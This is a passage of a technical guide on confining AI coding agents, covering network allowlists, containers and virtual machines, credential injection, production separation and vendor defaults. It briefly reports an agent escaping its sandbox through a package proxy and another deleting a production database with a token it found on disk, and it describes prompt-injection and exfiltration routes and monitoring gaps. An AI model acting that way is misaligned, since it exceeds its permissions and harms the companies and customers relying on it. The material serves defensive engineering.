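A company can also restrict which programs may connect to a destination. NVIDIA's *Which open-source agent sandbox enforces per-binary network allowlists to prevent data exfiltration?* (2026) describes OpenShell, a sandbox that permits a connection only if a rule lists both the destination and the program trying to connect. The retailer could let npm contact the package registry while denying the same access to a script the agent has just written. This would not stop the agent from misusing npm.

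Package registries accept uploads as well as downloads, and Formal lists npm packages among the ways credentials could leak. Downloads carry a different risk because they bring other people's code into the sandbox. The INNOQ developer accepts that risk so that agents can install what a project needs.

A company can reduce both risks by changing the rules during a task. In Vercel's example, the sandbox has open internet access while it downloads packages and input data. Before the agent starts, the allowlist shrinks to the service that runs the model, and it later opens to one storage location for the results. This works well when the team knows in advance which packages a task needs. Code from those packages can run during installation, so private data should arrive after network access is restricted, if possible.

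A longer allowlist is less likely to block a task, but it lets the agent reach more domains. Davidovich and colleagues used a list of 205 domains adapted from the default for Claude Code's cloud sessions. Of 89 test tasks, 36 had reference solutions that needed at least one outside domain, and the list omitted 21 of the 30 domains involved. Blocked network access alone made only one task impossible, because in the other cases the agent could get an equivalent file from a permitted host. An agent following an attacker's instructions could also use any of the 205 domains.

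The retailer could shorten its list by running an internal package server that fetches approved libraries from the public registries, so the sandbox needs only one destination for packages. It would have to keep that server patched and separate from its other systems. According to a GitLab analysis reported by InfoQ (2026), a model in an OpenAI evaluation escaped its sandbox through a flaw in a package proxy it was allowed to use.

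## How are an agent's files and processes isolated from the rest of the machine?

Stopping an agent from deleting a folder or changing another program's settings takes limits on files and processes, which egress control does not provide. The network rules depend on these limits too, because an agent that can edit the proxy's allowlist can add blocked destinations to it.

Four isolation mechanisms are in common use. They differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of the operating system, through which every program opens files, starts other programs and makes connections. The host is the machine that runs the sandbox. The setup and slowdown ratings below come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

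| Mechanism | Shared with the host | What the agent can usually read and write | Setup | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | Kernel and file system | Reads most files, writes to the project | Low | Very low |
| Container | Kernel | Its own files and any folders added to it | Medium | Low |
| gVisor | Kernel, through an intermediary | The same as a container | Medium | Medium to high |
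| Virtual machine | Hardware, through an intermediary | Its own disk and any folders added to it | Medium to high | High |

### Operating-system rules

Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, attaches a set of rules to a program, and the kernel checks the program's requests against them. On Linux, bubblewrap instead gives the program an altered view of the file system. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven harnesses, describes how Codex uses bubblewrap. Codex first makes the whole file system read-only, then makes the project folder writable, and finally makes a few sensitive folders inside the project read-only again. On machines where bubblewrap cannot run properly, Codex falls back on Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up some of its own access.

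Seatbelt needs no installation on macOS, and on Linux OpenAI tells users to install bubblewrap with one command. Windows has no ready equivalent. Wiesen considered AppContainer, the sandbox built into Windows, but it suits apps whose access needs are known in advance. Microsoft's disposable virtual machine would have cut Codex off from the developer's files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows does not include it. Codex therefore runs commands under a separate Windows account, which requires administrator rights to set up.

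By default, that account could not read the developer's home directory. OpenAI granted it access because Codex's commands are meant to be able to read whatever the developer can. This keeps ordinary tools working, but it removes protection that Windows would have given the developer's keys.

### Containers and gVisor

A container has its own file system, list of running programs and network settings, but it uses the host's kernel. The agent sees only the files built into the container and any host folders that somebody mounts, or makes available inside it. It therefore can't read a forgotten key elsewhere on the host, as it might under operating-system rules, which usually require a company to name the files it wants to hide.

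How well a container protects the machine depends heavily on its settings. In Anthropic's example, the container has no network connection except a channel to a proxy outside it. The agent runs without administrator rights, cannot change system files, and can use at most 2 GB of memory and 100 processes. The example also mounts the code read-only, which suits an agent that reviews code, but an agent that fixes code needs write access.

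Coding agents often have to build and run containers. Docker, which offers a virtual-machine alternative, points out that doing this inside a container requires "privileged mode", which greatly weakens the isolation. Running a second sandbox inside the container can also involve a compromise. According to NVIDIA's *Configure Claude Code Sandboxing in a Project Container*, bubblewrap works there in a reduced mode but still isolates files, processes and the network.

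A flaw in a shared kernel could also let hostile code escape from any container running on it. gVisor reduces this risk by intercepting a container's requests to the kernel and handling most of them itself. Hostile code would have to compromise gVisor first, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel.

A team can set up gVisor by installing it and adding a few lines to Docker's settings. Pure calculation runs at almost full speed, but simple requests to the kernel take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. Installing packages and compiling code often involve thousands of small files, so a company should time its own builds before choosing gVisor.

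### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host. Its isolation depends on the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine and imitates its hardware. For that reason, Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor.

Anthropic rates the overhead of virtual machines as high, but it varies a lot. Firecracker, a stripped-down design, can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. NVIDIA considers the overhead modest in many cases compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

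Ready-made products remove much of the setup. A University of Cambridge guide shows staff how to start Claude Code with a single command in Docker's sandbox, a small virtual machine. Only the current project is visible inside, though a developer can add a second one as read-only. The Claude login token stays on the host. The sandbox has its own copy of Docker's container service, so an agent can build containers without using the host's.

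An agent in a virtual machine can still damage any folder mounted with write access. Anthropic's Cowork has a setting that lets the agent write to a folder but not delete from it, though the agent can still ruin a file by overwriting it. For source code, a copy of the project's history on a server the agent cannot alter gives better protection.

Researchers have found flaws in both sandboxes and network filters, so a company needs several layers and has to install updates promptly.

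### One command or the whole agent

Claude Code's built-in sandbox surrounds each shell command and anything the command starts. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains what remains outside:

- **Built-in file tools**, which the harness uses to read and edit files itself. Permission rules govern these.
- **Hooks**, which run on the host without the sandbox's limits.
- **Tool servers**, add-on programs that connect the agent to services such as a database or bug tracker. They also run unrestricted on the host.

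The agent can therefore reach the same file through a file tool or a shell command, and an administrator has to restrict both. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* tells staff that the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. NVIDIA warns of the reverse mistake, in which a rule stops the file tool from opening a password file but shell commands can still print it.

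Permission rules and the sandbox also differ in who can loosen them. A developer cannot reopen a file that an administrator has centrally denied through a permission rule. The sandbox, however, combines settings from several levels, and a rule that allows reading overrides one that forbids it, so a developer can widen access unless the administrator has also locked those settings.

Putting the whole agent inside one boundary covers all these routes. A container or virtual machine can do this, and so can Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the entire Claude Code process. Anthropic says the command sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work. The runtime is still a test release and needs more configuration, because the agent must reach its model and write to its own settings and temporary folders. If its settings file is missing,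 the runtime still starts, with the network blocked and very few writable folders, so a company cannot assume from a successful start that its policy has loaded.

A harness outside the sandbox can also run a command outside it, if hidden instructions or a tired user's approval lead it to do so. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, where nothing could grant such an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the harness out so that Claude could still respond and help with the fault, but kept code execution inside. It judged the loss of security to be minimal. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some had to communicate with programs on the host, and now leaves it to administrators to decide which to allow.

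Even a partial sandbox can stop a mistaken command from erasing the home directory, but in July 2026, six of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined had no built-in operating-system isolation. Pi is one of the six, and its developers argue in the documentation that a partial sandbox inside the harness "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary." The Vermont warning suggests that people do misunderstand partial sandboxes this way. That is a good reason to explain their limits clearly, but a weak reason to leave them out.

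Stronger isolation can be harder to enforce. Claude Code can enforce only the command sandbox. A company can add a standard container to every project, but developers can still start Claude Code outside it unless the company's device-management software prevents them. If a small firm lacks such software and half its developers would ignore the container, it may get more protection from giving everyone the command sandbox.

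### Configuration files and secrets

An agent with write access to a whole project can normally also change the harness's configuration files there. If it adds a hook or a tool server, that program may run without the sandbox's restrictions the next time somebody starts the agent. NVIDIA warns that a hostile hook saved in a shared project can affect everyone who copies the project. Changes to a rules file such as CLAUDE.md can also influence the agent in every later session.

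NVIDIA therefore wants changes to these files blocked even inside the project, with no option for the user to approve one, so a person has to edit them by hand. Codex keeps its own settings folder and Git's folder read-only by default. Git's folder can contain scripts that run whenever a developer saves a change to the project's history. Anthropic's runtime blocks a similar set of files, but a company has to add others, because the agent needs write access to the folder that holds Claude Code's settings.

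Build scripts are harder to protect because changing them is often part of the task. OpenAI's *Permissions* advises treating changes to these scripts as sensitive, since another person or program may later run the scripts outside the sandbox. Someone should read the changes before the project is run on an unprotected machine.

Reading files outside the project is dangerous mainly because the home directory contains keys. Anthropic also warns about files that store plain-text Git passwords or package registry tokens. Egress rules alone do not protect these secrets, because an agent could still use them at a permitted destination.

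Hiding the whole home directory can break tools that keep their settings in it. NVIDIA suggests allowing only the necessary reads, ideally only while the sandbox starts. *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, from the software firm makandra, blocks the home directory for sandboxed commands and then reopens selected paths. It also runs Git commands outside the sandbox, so the file rules don't apply to them.

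### An example policy

The retailer could use the following policy for an agent that upgrades libraries in its web shop. It follows the format that OpenAI documents for Codex, which was still in beta in the autumn of 2026.

```toml
default_permissions = "web-shop"

[permissions.web-shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.web-shop.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.web-shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
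".env" = "deny"

[permissions.web-shop.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.web-shop.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

The policy starts from Codex's standard profile, which allows writing in the project and temporary folders but protects the configuration folders. It then denies access to the rest of the disk, except for the system folders that common tools need. The agent's commands cannot open `.env`, the file inside the project that holds the shop's passwords. The commands can connect only to npm's public registry. The harness contacts the model from outside the sandbox, so the model's address does not have to be on the list of allowed addresses.

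Under this policy, the agent's commands can edit the shop's code, download packages and run tests, but they can't read the developer's SSH keys or other projects. The retailer would probably have to adjust the policy after the first attempt. npm normally keeps downloaded files in a folder in the home directory, so the team would have to allow access to that folder or move it. Any test that reads `.env` would fail until the team supplied harmless test values another way. The policy doesn't cover tool servers and other connected services, which rely on their own controls.

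### Disposable and long-lived environments

NVIDIA warns that a sandbox that runs for months may accumulate saved credentials, generated scripts and code from earlier projects. An attacker who misleads the agent during a minor task could reach secrets left from a more important one.

One solution is to create a new container for each task and destroy it afterwards, as Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* describes. NVIDIA also accepts rebuilding on a schedule, such as once a week for a virtual machine. Frequent rebuilding leaves less behind, but the team must wait for each new environment to install its tools. A prepared template containing the tools but no secrets would shorten the wait.

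Destroying the environment does not undo changes to a project folder mounted from the host. An overlay file system can hold those changes in a separate layer, so a developer can inspect them before applying or discarding them. This can also keep hostile instructions that an agent has saved in a project file from reaching the next environment with the code.

### The monitoring blind spot

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their laptops to monitor running programs for signs of an attack. When Anthropic introduced Cowork, corporate security teams asked why their EDR could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that contained the agent also kept the EDR software out, so the agent's activity showed up only as a single running program. This is a serious problem for a company that has promised customers or auditors that it monitors every device.

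Anthropic partly addresses this by letting administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, though it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Such logs may also be hard to interpret. Anthropic notes that when hidden instructions lead an agent to send data out through an approved tool, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. OpenAI also logs its own staff's use of Codex so that it can audit what the agent did.

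A proxy outside the virtual machine can record each connection as it happens, but without decryption it shows little beyond the destination. A company that builds its own virtual machines can also install monitoring software inside them, but an agent that gained administrator rights there might be able to turn it off. Isolating the agent with operating-system rules instead avoids most of the monitoring problem, because its commands run as ordinary programs on the host, where EDR can observe them. A company that depends on live monitoring may reasonably prefer these rules for everyday work, even though it gives up the protection of a separate kernel.

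## How are credentials and production systems kept out of an agent's reach?

Isolation protects the machine an agent runs on. How much damage the agent can do to systems elsewhere depends mainly on its credentials.

### The developer's keys or the agent's own

An agent can inherit the developer's keys without any extra setup, but its task may need very few of them. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with no credentials and adding only those the task requires. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts logged-in sessions as well as keys towards an agent's blast radius. A company that hides its key files but leaves the cloud client logged in therefore still exposes that session to the agent.

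The same advice, from August 2026, tells organisations to give each agent its own identity. On a code host or cloud platform, this usually means a separate account with its own permissions. As with Azure SRE Agent, an administrator can then restrict the agent without affecting anyone else, and the logs show whether the agent or the developer made a change. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes this approach for the agents that help run Google's services. Google bars these agents from using their developers' standing credentials, because with those credentials a single mistaken prompt could bring down systems worldwide.

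A long-lived token works until someone revokes it, so a copy in a forgotten settings file can stay dangerous for years. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, says the agent in the PocketOS deletion used a long-lived token it had found on disk. NVIDIA prefers a broker, a service that issues a short-lived token when a task needs one. *How to Run Claude Code and Cursor Agents Against Real Infrastructure* (Philogene, 2026) also recommends short-lived tokens, though Philogene's company, Qovery, sells the kind of temporary environment the article proposes.

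Expiry limits the damage from a stolen or forgotten token. It does little against mistakes during the task, since an agent can delete a database with one request while the token is still valid.

### One request under credential injection

When a decrypting proxy adds a secret to a request outside the sandbox, this is called credential injection. Suppose the retailer's agent has upgraded the library and now needs to open a pull request on GitHub. In Tracekit Box, the open-source sandbox that Ghosh describes, the request would go as follows:

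1. Before the task starts, the developer gives the GitHub token to a program on the host. The developer binds it to one destination, `api.github.com`, and to one header, the labelled field of a web request that carries the credential.
2. Inside the virtual machine, the agent finds a placeholder where the token would normally be. It consists of a label and 32 hexadecimal digits.
3. The agent's command sends GitHub a request with the placeholder in the usual header.
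4. The proxy on the host decrypts the request and checks the destination and header. It then replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub over a new encrypted connection.
5. GitHub accepts the token and opens the pull request. If the response repeats the token, the proxy blanks it out before passing the response back.

If hidden instructions told the agent to send the token to an attacker, it could send only the placeholder. The proxy blocks and records a misplaced placeholder in any traffic it can read. A placeholder could leave through an encrypted connection that the proxy does not read, but it would be useless to the attacker. Box also leaves credential files such as `.env` out of the copy of the project it gives the agent, and rejects any other file that contains the token.

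Docker's sandbox has a similar feature, but a stored key for a standard service is available to every sandbox by default, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*. A company with several projects should therefore tie each key to the sandbox that needs it. Docker can also mask some secrets in a service's responses, but it warns that this may fail, for example if the service splits a secret across two fields.

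### What an injected token still permits

The proxy adds the token to any request that fits its rules, whether the request serves the user's task or an attacker's instructions. If the token permits deleting a repository, the agent can delete it without seeing the token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything it might do there.

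Docker's GitHub example shows how easily a company could overlook this. It takes the token from the developer's own logged-in GitHub client, so the agent can't read the token but has all its permissions. SSH keys raise the same problem. Docker can keep them on the host and let programs in the sandbox request signatures, so the agent can still log in to any server that accepts the developer's key and that the network rules allow. In both cases, the company would do better to create a separate credential with fewer permissions and inject that one.

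The proxy can also apply narrower rules. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system that adds a token only if the host, the type of request and the start of the page address all match. The retailer could use such a rule to let an agent open pull requests for the web shop but not change the repository's settings. In Zhao's tests, all 80 attacks succeeded without the system and none succeeded with it. Switching off any one component let the corresponding attacks through. Zhao designed both the attacks and the defences, so the tests are better evidence that each part works as intended than that the whole system would stop an independent attacker.

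A proxy rule that filters requests by address can only separate actions that have different addresses. The hosting company Railway's API receives every request at a single address, so a proxy cannot distinguish a read from a deletion unless it also interprets the request's contents. A company using such a service has to rely mostly on limiting what the agent's token is allowed to do.

### Counting what a token reaches

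Railway offers tokens for a whole account, for one workspace (a team's shared area) or for one environment in one project. Railway's *Public API* explains that an account token can do anything its owner can do, in every workspace.

Suppose the retailer hosts four projects in its Railway workspace: the web shop, the stock system, the loyalty scheme and a reporting tool. Each project has a production environment and a staging environment, where the team tests changes before release, and each environment has one database. One developer has full rights in that workspace and also helps run a charity's website, which is a fifth project in another workspace and has the same layout.

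| Token given to the agent | Projects it reaches | Databases it reaches | Of these, production databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's account token | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| A token for the retailer's workspace | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| A token for the web shop's staging environment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent working on the web shop could use the account token to delete the charity's database. If it had only the staging token, the worst it could do directly would be to destroy a test database that the team can rebuild, provided staging is separate from production. If the staging settings include a production password, an agent that reads them can reach production as well.

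A workspace token can also open projects that the person who supplies it can't see. Railway lets a company limit which projects each employee can see, but those limits don't apply to a workspace token because it isn't tied to any employee. Railway advises customers to treat the token as administrator access. A developer who can see only two of the retailer's four projects would expose all four by giving an agent a workspace token.

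### Keeping the agent's network away from production

Internal machines usually have addresses from ranges reserved for private networks, such as those beginning with 10 or 192.168. Blocking these ranges can keep an agent away from internal databases and administration pages without anyone having to list them. Docker's *Network policies* documented such a rule as the default in March 2026. The rule blocked private networks and the host's own services but left the rest of the internet open, so it protected internal systems without preventing exfiltration. Docker also skipped the address check for any explicitly allowed host.

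On a cloud server, a company also needs to block the agent's access to the metadata service, which supplies the server's temporary credentials. An agent that started with no keys could use this service to obtain the rights of the server's assigned role. The service's address varies between providers, and some addresses lie outside the usual local range, so Ghosh's sandbox lists them individually and refuses them even if they are on the allowlist. A company can also give the agent's server a role with few or no rights.

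Address rules do not help when production has a public address. The most important example is a cloud provider's own API, because developers often use the same API to manage both test and production systems. Separate cloud accounts for development and production work better. An identity in the development account has no rights in the production account unless someone grants them, so even a misled agent with full control of the development account couldn't delete the live database.

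*Minions*, from the payments company Stripe, describes unattended coding agents that run on disposable cloud machines in a test environment, with no access to real user data, production services or arbitrary internet addresses. Because a mistake affects only one of these machines, the agents run with full permissions and no approval prompts. Stripe merges more than 1,300 of their pull requests each week, all reviewed by people. It built the environment for its human engineers long before coding agents existed, and prepares machines in advance so that a new one is ready within ten seconds. A small firm could not easily match that speed, but it could keep production credentials out of its test environment.

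Build servers need the same separation because they often hold the key used to publish new versions. An agent can work on a build runner (a machine that carries out build jobs) that doesn't have this key. Another job can then publish the agent's changes after a person has reviewed them. At Stripe, ordinary code, rather than the model, pushes the agent's changes to the shared repository.

Edited build instructions are still a risk. Ghosh's sandbox applies changes to these files only with a person's explicit consent, and its version for GitHub's build service never applies them. A company without such a tool could require a second reviewer for these changes.

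### Copies of production data

Some faults appear only with real data. An agent can investigate them without risking the main database by using a read replica, a read-only copy that follows the original. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, lets Claude run arbitrary Ruby code against production data through a replica. The company blocks access to critical tables, requires a company login and records each use. Intercom reports no problems so far and says the five heaviest users at last count were non-engineers, such as design managers and support staff.

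A replica prevents changes to the database, but the agent can still read the data. In *Giving Claude Code read-only access to my self-hosted install?*, a discussion on the support forum for the Discourse forum software, one commenter warns that read-only access would expose private messages, hashed passwords and API keys. The commenter recommends a duplicate site without the sensitive data, but concedes that someone has to keep it up to date and that some faults can't be reproduced there. Customer messages may also contain hidden instructions, so an agent that reads them needs strict egress control.

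An application with read-only access to its database may still be able to change other systems. Wunder's *Interacting with Production*, a company handbook, describes a diagnostic copy of the firm's application that reads from a replica but still holds working keys for outside services, and warns that staff can cause side effects through them. An agent given such a copy might be able to email a customer even if it couldn't alter that customer's record. The company should replace those keys with test keys before giving an agent access.

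Backups are the last defence if separation fails, but only if the credential that can delete the data cannot also delete the backups. Railway now delays the deletion of backups that would otherwise be deleted with their data, according to daily.dev. Copying backups to a separate cloud account is safer, if the agent's identity has no rights there. The retailer could check this by trying to delete a test backup with the agent's identity. It should also restore a backup from time to time to make sure it works.

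### Ops agents that only diagnose

An ops agent can't do its job from a test environment because the fault it has to find is in production. But it usually needs to read far more than it changes, so a read-only role may be enough for many tasks.

Heberling's *Getting Claude Code off my laptop and onto shared compute* describes an agent built by a team's only operations engineer. When a deployment to Amazon's cloud fails, a build server starts Claude Code, which inspects the failed system with a read-only role and posts a likely cause in the team's Slack. In one case it identified a missing setting, and the developer added it and deployed again without asking for help.

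Heberling acknowledges that the role, Amazon's general read-only one, is broader than the task requires and covers only the add-on server through which Claude queries Amazon's cloud. Commands that Claude runs directly on the build server might therefore have different rights, so anyone copying the design should restrict the build server's own role too.

### Changes that a person applies

The online legal-services company LegalZoom lets agents prepare changes to production data. LegalZoom's *Earning the Right to Act* describes a support agent that reads a faulty customer record, drafts the exact correction and posts it in a Slack thread with buttons to approve or reject it. Only members of an authorised group can approve, and a stricter version requires the approver to be someone other than the proposer. The company's own software then rereads the record and applies the change only if the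 old values still match, since somebody may have edited the record in the meantime.

This design never shows the model the function that writes to the database. That prevents unwanted writes if the agent can act only through a fixed list of functions. An agent with a shell could write its own database request, so a company copying the design must also keep the database password where the agent's commands can't read it.

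LegalZoom accepts that approval slows down every change, and relaxes the two-person rule where few people are on call. Its incident agent is instead read-only by default when it works fully autonomously, because a request for approval might not reach anyone in time during an incident. The agent can still open draft pull requests, and it labels uncertain ones as speculative. The commercial product described in incident.io's *You stay in control* also limits its agent to pull requests that a person must merge.

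Reviewers need to know more than the proposed change. LegalZoom traced every wrong fix to missing context. In the worst cases, an agent that could see only one code repository repaired a symptom there when the fault was in another service. Such a fix looks reasonable to a reviewer who sees only the same repository. LegalZoom now gives the agent live measurements, recent deployments and notes on how its services depend on each other, and says this helped much more than rewording the prompts.

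Google's agents cannot run scripts on production systems directly. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that the agents instead send each proposed action to a separate service, which does a dry run to predict the effects without changing anything. The service also confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for conflicting work. Actions for minor incidents can then proceed automatically, while critical operations and any action that looks unusually risky at that moment wait for an engineer. Few ordinary companies could build such a service, but many deployment tools already offer a dry run, and a small team could require its output with every proposal.

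### Deletion protection and temporary rights

Deletion protection delays or blocks the permanent removal of important data, whoever requests it. Railway's website kept deleted storage volumes, which hold databases, for 48 hours so they could be restored, but its API erased them immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) reports that the company added the same delay to the API after an agent used it to delete a customer's production database. A company should therefore test deletion protection through the interface its agents use.

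A 48-hour delay is fairly short. The retailer would notice a missing shop database within minutes, but if an agent deleted a rarely used archive on Friday evening, the loss could be permanent before anyone returned on Monday. The delay also applies only to deletion of the whole volume, so if an agent emptied the tables inside it, the team would have to restore them from a backup.

When an ops agent has to make a change itself, the company can give it temporary rights. Kubernetes (2026), an open-source project for running containers across many machines, describes a way to do this for staff who debug production systems. Administrators give rights only to groups, such as the on-call team for one service. A broker adds a person to the group when needed and removes them afterwards. The broker can also limit which commands the person may use, and can approve some requests automatically while sending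 others to a colleague.

The same arrangement could work for an agent with its own identity. The retailer's ops agent might diagnose a fault with read-only rights, then ask to restart the web shop's servers. Once an engineer agreed, the broker would add the agent to a group whose only right is to restart those servers, and remove it after half an hour. The agent could not be added to any group that can delete the database. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports similar advice from May 2026 to revoke elevated access as soon as a task is complete.

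A company also needs a way to stop an agent mid-task. Google's engineers can pause all agent actions at once or withdraw the agents' right to act without approval. According to Turner, the NCSC advises that stopping the agent's process may not be enough and that a company should also be able to cut the agent's network access quickly. Disabling the agent's identity is a sensible further step, but some services keep accepting tokens they have already issued until those tokens expire. An engineer who relies on this step should find out beforehand how long the tokens last.

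## What do the main coding tools restrict by default?

Many of the limits described so far are settings, so a company starts with only those its vendor has turned on by default. Vendors' defaults differ widely and change often. In March 2026, Docker gave every new sandbox access to the whole internet but not to private networks. By December, according to Docker's *Local policy*, it asked new users to choose between open access, a baseline list of destinations, and a locked-down mode without that list.

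The table shows each tool's default behavior. GitLab's row covers agents that run on build machines, and Cursor's covers only its cloud agent.

| Tool | Sandbox | Open network access | Files within reach | Outside the limits | What an administrator can set | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local | Off | Whatever the developer can reach | Whatever the developer can reach | With the sandbox on: file tools, hooks, tool servers | Sandbox, domains, readable paths | 28 Nov 2026 |
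| Claude Code, cloud | Virtual machine | Package registries, code hosts, cloud services | The session's own machine | GitHub, connectors, hosts with a stored secret | Shared environments, but no company-wide domain list | 22 Nov 2026 |
| Codex, local | On | None | Reads almost everything, writes to the project | Tool servers and connected services | Permitted sandbox modes and approval policies | Undated |
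| Codex, cloud | Container | None after setup | The task's own container | Setup scripts | Domains and request types, per environment | May 2026 |
| Cursor, cloud | Virtual machine | Everything | The agent's own machine | No network limit to begin with | Permitted destinations | Undated |
| GitHub Copilot, cloud | Firewall on | GitHub and common package sources | A GitHub Actions machine | Tool servers and setup steps | Firewall and allowlist, per repository | April 2026 |
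| GitLab Duo, remote | On if the job can start it | The company's GitLab site and the agent service | Writes to the project and `/tmp`, cannot read SSH keys | Jobs in which the sandbox fails to start | Domains, and whether to require the sandbox | 29 Nov 2026 |
| Docker Sandboxes | Virtual machine | Whatever level the user picks | Folders the developer mounts | Choice of folders and tool servers | An organisation policy over the user's choices | 4 Dec 2026 |

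### Cloud agents and local agents

Cloud agents tend to start with restricted internet access, while local agents tend to start with the same access as the developer. A vendor builds the cloud machine for the task, so it can leave out whatever the task doesn't need, and a blocked connection can break only that task. On a laptop, a strict default would break some of the developer's existing tools, and the vendor can't predict which ones. Local Codex is an exception because its sandbox is on by default and blocks network access.

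Default network access also varies widely among cloud agents. Codex blocks all internet access after setup, while Cursor's agent can reach any site. A company that moves its agents to the cloud for safety should check this setting first.

The cloud restrictions also have gaps that a customer may not expect. Anthropic says that a cloud session's allowlist does not cover GitHub requests, connectors to outside services or requests to any host with a stored secret. If the retailer stores a key for its parcel carrier's API, for example, every session in that environment can reach the carrier, even with network access set to "None".

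GitHub requests from these sessions go through a separate proxy. It allows API requests only for the repositories attached to the session, and it rejects attempts to delete a branch. But it doesn't limit which branches the agent can update, so the company has to protect its main branch on GitHub.

Copilot's firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell tool. Tool servers and the customer's own setup steps run outside it. GitHub warns that a sophisticated attack may get past the firewall and advises customers not to treat it as a comprehensive security solution.

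### Operating-system limits and permission rules

A harness applies a permission rule by checking a command before it runs, whereas an operating-system sandbox also restricts any processes the command starts. Barbaste and colleagues found both approaches among the eleven harnesses they studied. Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and the research tool Mini-SWE-Agent all have some form of operating-system or container isolation. Claude Code does too, but the user has to turn it on. Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Pi have none built in. Hermes has none when it runs directly on the developer's machine, but it can also run commands in a container or on a remote server.

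Some of the tools without a sandbox have detailed rules about what the agent can do. OpenCode breaks each shell command into its parts and works out which files a command such as "move" or "delete" would affect. It asks the user before accessing anything outside the project or reading a `.env` file, and by default allows almost everything else. Hermes refuses a short list of catastrophic commands, such as wiping a disk, even if the user has switched off approvals. It reads the approval setting only at startup, so hidden instructions can't change it during a session.

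These rules can prevent many accidents and work on any operating system, but they depend on the developers having foreseen the form a harmful command would take.

Codex's rules can allow or forbid a command, a second model can review anything that would otherwise need the user's approval, and a sandbox limits whatever runs. If the reviewing model times out or gives an unreadable answer, Codex treats that as a refusal. A default installation of Claude Code has comparable rules and a reviewing model, but its sandbox is off. Until someone turns the sandbox on, Claude Code is closer to OpenCode than to Codex in this respect.

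A company can't use a tool's size or popularity to judge what it restricts by default. Hermes, with about 642,000 lines of code, and OpenCode, with about 578,000, are among the largest systems in the study. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that developers choose whether to include a sandbox, and that having one doesn't simply follow from a tool's size. They describe how the tools are built but did not test whether the limits hold under attack.

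GitLab's product is another example of that choice. It uses Anthropic's own sandbox runtime, but GitLab applies it automatically.

### Sandboxes that fail open

Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default, meaning that Claude Code carries on without it when it breaks. On Linux, the sandbox needs two additional programs, and if either is missing, Claude Code runs commands with no sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*. A developer may therefore turn on the sandbox in the settings and still have commands run outside it.

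GitLab's sandbox can fail in the same way. According to *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the sandbox starts only if the job's container image includes Anthropic's runtime and the job has the system privileges the runtime needs. Otherwise the agent runs without the sandbox, and the job log shows a warning. The company's domain lists then have no effect, and the agent can reach anything the build machine can.

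Both vendors let an administrator change this, so that Claude Code refuses to start or the GitLab job fails. GitLab cautions that its version is not a guarantee, because the check looks for a particular command and a project that supplies its own image controls what that command does. GitLab suggests a firewall on the build machine to limit jobs that run without the sandbox. That firewall would also limit jobs from a project that had replaced the command.

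### What a recommended allowlist admits

A vendor's list of allowed domains has to suit customers who use every common programming language, so it is much longer than any one company needs. Codex cloud offers a list called "Common dependencies" to customers who turn on internet access, and in May 2026 it contained 71 domains. Many are package registries, but the list also includes `google.com`, `microsoft.com` and `azure.com`. Customers can limit requests to the types that normally only read data, which blocks ordinary uploads to all of these sites.

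The default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions is broader. It allows every address under `amazonaws.com` and `googleapis.com`, plus Cloudflare's storage service and two log-collection services. Builds often download files from such places. But anyone can rent storage from Amazon, so the list is weak protection against an attacker who has a cloud account.

GitLab's recommended list is narrower for Amazon domains, but it still allows Amazon's storage service. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that the domains on it could be used to exfiltrate data. Leaving it off seems the better default for a company that does not yet know what its builds need.

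Copilot's recommended list of allowed hosts is on by default. It covers operating-system packages, container registries, language registries, certificate authorities and the sites that supply browsers for automated testing. GitHub's April 2026 page says that turning the list off is likely to increase the risk of unauthorised access. But if the firewall stays on, turning the list off should reduce that risk, because the agent can then reach fewer hosts. Administrators could confuse this setting with the separate switch for the firewall itself, and turning that off does open everything.

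Docker's "Balanced" level also allows code hosts and cloud services, and a single command prints the full list. Its rules for web traffic can match the request type and page address, so a company can permit only part of a service.

The retailer could clear the "Allow package managers" box in its Claude cloud environment and enter only npm's registry. The INNOQ developer needed 12 entries, so a short list is realistic for a team that works in one or two languages.

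### What happens to a blocked request

When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, or to a comment on it, that gives the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer can then see, for example, that a library upgrade also tried to contact an unfamiliar server. The warning also helps a team find out which host to add to its allowlist.

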